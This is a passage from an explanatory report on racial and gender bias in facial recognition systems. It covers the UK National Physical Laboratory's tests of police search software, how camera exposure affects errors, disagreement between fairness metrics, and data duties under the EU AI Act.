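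The rate in this example is per person scanned. With 1,000 people on the watchlist, the system makes 1,000 comparisons for each passer-by. If 1 in 10,000 *comparisons* produced a false match, about 9,500 of the 100,000 people would trigger at least one alert. Keeping the total at 10 would require a false match rate of about 1 in 10 million comparisons. Some search algorithms don't compare faces one by one, so this arithmetic can't replace a test.

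Real systems can have false match rates well below 1 in 10,000. London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial and got one false match (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). A rate of 1 in 10,000 would have produced about 50. But one false match is too few to show whether the rate differs between groups, and the trial did not lead directly to any arrests.

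### The British test of a police search system

British police search some 19 million custody photographs about 25,000 times a month to identify suspects recorded by CCTV, phones or doorbell cameras. On 4 December 2025 the government published *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory's independent test of the search software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5.

The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. It searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. In 3,513 searches the gallery contained another photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914 searches it did not, so any result above the threshold was a false positive.

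| Group | False positives at 0.70 | At 0.75 | At 0.80 | At 0.85 | Matches missed at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 17.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.5% |

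At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives in any group, but the system missed 13 percent of matches for Black people, compared with 9 percent for White people and 2 percent for Asian people. With no threshold, the right person was the top result in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so someone who saw only this figure would have thought the system almost perfect for everyone.

The ratios between groups are less certain than the gaps. At 0.80, the false positive rate for all White volunteers was 0.04 percent with an equally large standard error, as a single false positive would produce. The ratio of about 100 between Black and White women could easily be several times smaller or larger. But chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap, because the 9.9 percent rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 points.

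The ratio would also be different in the real database, which is about 100 times as large as the test gallery and has a different mix of people. In the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, Black women are 1 percent of the people in these six groups and White women are 13 percent. If the database's 19 million photographs have the same mix, they include about six times as many pictures of Black women as the test gallery did, and over 80 times as many of White women. If comparisons are also independent and people are mistaken only for members of their own group, about half of the searches at 0.80 for Black women who aren't in the database would return somebody, compared with about 8 percent for White women. The ratio would be 6 instead of 100, but both groups would have far more false positives than in the test.

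A false positive here mainly affects the person whose custody photograph comes up, who may become a suspect. The laboratory points out that whom the police search for can influence who comes up more than the algorithm does. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37 percent of the wrong top results when all groups were searched for equally often, and 9 percent when searches followed the arrest figures. That 9 percent is still about nine times their share of arrests.

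### What the police did about it

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the government published the test. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches with a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

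Some of the lost results must have been genuine leads and others false positives, but those two percentages don't show how many there were of each. DESIblitz reported that the police lead for the database defended the reversal as a way to protect the public from dangerous people. The ICO, the data regulator, heard about the bias only in late November 2025 and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

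The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, the system found over 99 percent of true matches at the operational setting. The laboratory's results suggest that this corresponds to a threshold of roughly 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women was about 10 percent or more.

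After publication, the Home Office relied mainly on human checks. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at every possible match, and the police reissued their guidance on these checks. By November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches, according to Wilding and Boffey, though nobody knows how many people officers questioned by mistake.

The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The inspectors reported in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of their findings. Some investigators did not know that a search result is a lead and not evidence, and some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag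 people from ethnic minorities. If that account is accurate, the human checks were weaker in practice than the Home Office had suggested. The same month, the government announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. In a second report, the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it on the same volunteers. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 on Idemia's own scale, the algorithm found every match and returned no false positives. At a higher threshold of 7,727, it missed 9.8 percent of matches for Black women and 4.7 percent for Black men. At a lower threshold of 2,010, 5 percent of searches gave a false positive, and only the differences between age groups were statistically significant.

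This very good result shows that large gaps are not inevitable. But the test included only 60 Black women, so even a perfect score doesn't rule out a problem that affects one in twenty. The pictures were also sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, which is far better than much CCTV footage. The real database is again about 100 times as large as the test gallery, so a threshold that gave no false positives in the test may give some in use. The Home Office plans to monitor the new service, according to its *Summary* (2025) of the second test.

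Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions of its software had significantly reduced the bias. The police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Updating sooner might have reduced the bias, although this rests on the vendor's own assessment.

### Errors that start in the camera

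Some errors come from how the picture is taken, before the recognition network receives it. NIST lists poor lighting, underexposure of dark skin and overexposure of light skin as causes of false non-matches. Height can also matter, because an unadjusted camera photographs very tall people from below.

If light skin reflects four times as much light as dark skin, a camera sensor collects four times as much light from it in the same exposure. The random noise in the light collected grows only with the square root of the amount, so the dark face has a quarter of the signal but half the noise, which halves its signal-to-noise ratio. Automatic exposure can make this worse, because a camera that faces a window or a white wall will often darken the whole picture, including the face.

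Oversampling may teach a network to make better use of dim pictures, but it cannot restore details the camera never recorded, such as the edge of an eyelid. Lighting the face better or setting the exposure for the face instead of the whole scene can help the camera record them. A longer exposure also collects more light, but it blurs people who are moving.

*Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence that cameras matter. The researchers measured how much light the skin of 363 volunteers reflected and had eleven commercial systems photograph them. Volunteers with darker skin had slower transactions and lower similarity scores between two pictures of the same person. Skin reflectance predicted these effects better than self-reported race. The effect on the scores differed between the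 systems and was almost negligible for the most accurate one. A single algorithm compared the pictures from all eleven, so the difference must have come mainly from how the systems took them.

Those results concern photographs of the same person, and false matches may not follow the same pattern. *Issues Related to Face Recognition Accuracy Varying Based on Race and Skin Tone*, a 2020 study by Krishnapriya, Albiero and colleagues, found that at a fixed threshold, two recognition networks had a higher false match rate for African-Americans and a higher false non-match rate for white people. The researchers found no clear evidence that darker skin caused the higher false match rate.

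In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022) examined the brightness of both faces in each pair. Two different people were more likely to match falsely if both faces were underexposed or both overexposed, since either fault removes detail that would tell them apart. If one face was much brighter than the other, the similarity score fell, which can make a system miss a true match. The researchers recommend adjusting the lighting for each person.

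A buyer can find out which part of a system is at fault by photographing the same volunteers with the existing camera and again with good lighting, then running both sets through the same algorithm. If the gap closes with the better pictures, new lamps may be a cheaper remedy than a new algorithm. The British tests used the same photographs with different algorithms, and Idemia's made no errors at suitable thresholds, so camera faults alone cannot explain the gaps in Cognitec's results.

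### When fairness measures disagree

Vendors and regulators often want one number for fairness, but reasonable measures can rank the same results in opposite orders. Two that NIST uses, and that an international standard requires, are

maximum over geometric mean = highest group rate ÷ (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

Gini coefficient = (sum of the differences between all pairs of groups) ÷ ((n − 1) × sum of the group rates)

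where x₁ to xₙ are the error rates of the n groups. The first measure is 1 if all groups have the same rate. The second is the one Linghu and colleagues used for false matches. Applied to the false positive rates of the Cognitec system, they give:

| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Highest minus lowest | Highest ÷ lowest | Maximum over geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
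| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 5.5 points | about 140 | 5.7 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 21.3 points | 9.9 | 2.3 | 0.48 |
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 39.4 points | 4.4 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

The system is fairest at 0.70 by the last three measures, but at 0.80 by the simple difference. At 0.70, half the searches for Black people who are not in the gallery return somebody. NIST has struggled with this problem, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. An algorithm with almost no errors for one group and slightly more for another can look worse by a ratio than one that is less accurate for both.

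The type of error matters as well. At 0.90 the Cognitec system had no false positives, so the difference in false positive rates between groups was zero and the ratios were undefined, but it missed matches more often for Black people than for any other group. At 0.80 it missed matches most often for White people (1.3 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for Black people), but its false positive rate was far higher for Black people. To combine the two errors into one score, somebody has to decide how many missed suspects are as bad as one innocent person under suspicion. This isn't a statistical question, and the answer will differ between a passport gate and a police search.

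In *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, Sanon (2026) reports that research by the testing company Fime and academic partners also concluded that no single measure is reliable. A buyer is better off with each group's error rates and a limit on each kind of error that applies to every group. A system can't meet such limits by making more errors on the groups it recognises best.

### Data duties under the EU's AI Act

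The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the data as well as the finished system. It classes remote biometric identification, such as scanning a crowd for people on a watchlist, as high-risk. Systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity are not in that category, so the high-risk rules may not apply to an ordinary passport gate.

For high-risk systems, the data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the people the system will be used on and the setting where it will operate. Developers must look for likely biases and gaps in the data and take steps to address them. Where appropriate, the instructions for use must include the system's performance for specific groups.

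The Act does not set a minimum share for any group or require equal error rates, so regulators and courts will have to decide much of what "sufficiently representative" means. A developer of a system meant to scan crowds in Paris or Brussels would still struggle to defend a training set with almost no very dark-skinned people, or a test set with only five.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to such systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports the change. Until then, buyers who want error rates by group should require them in the contract.
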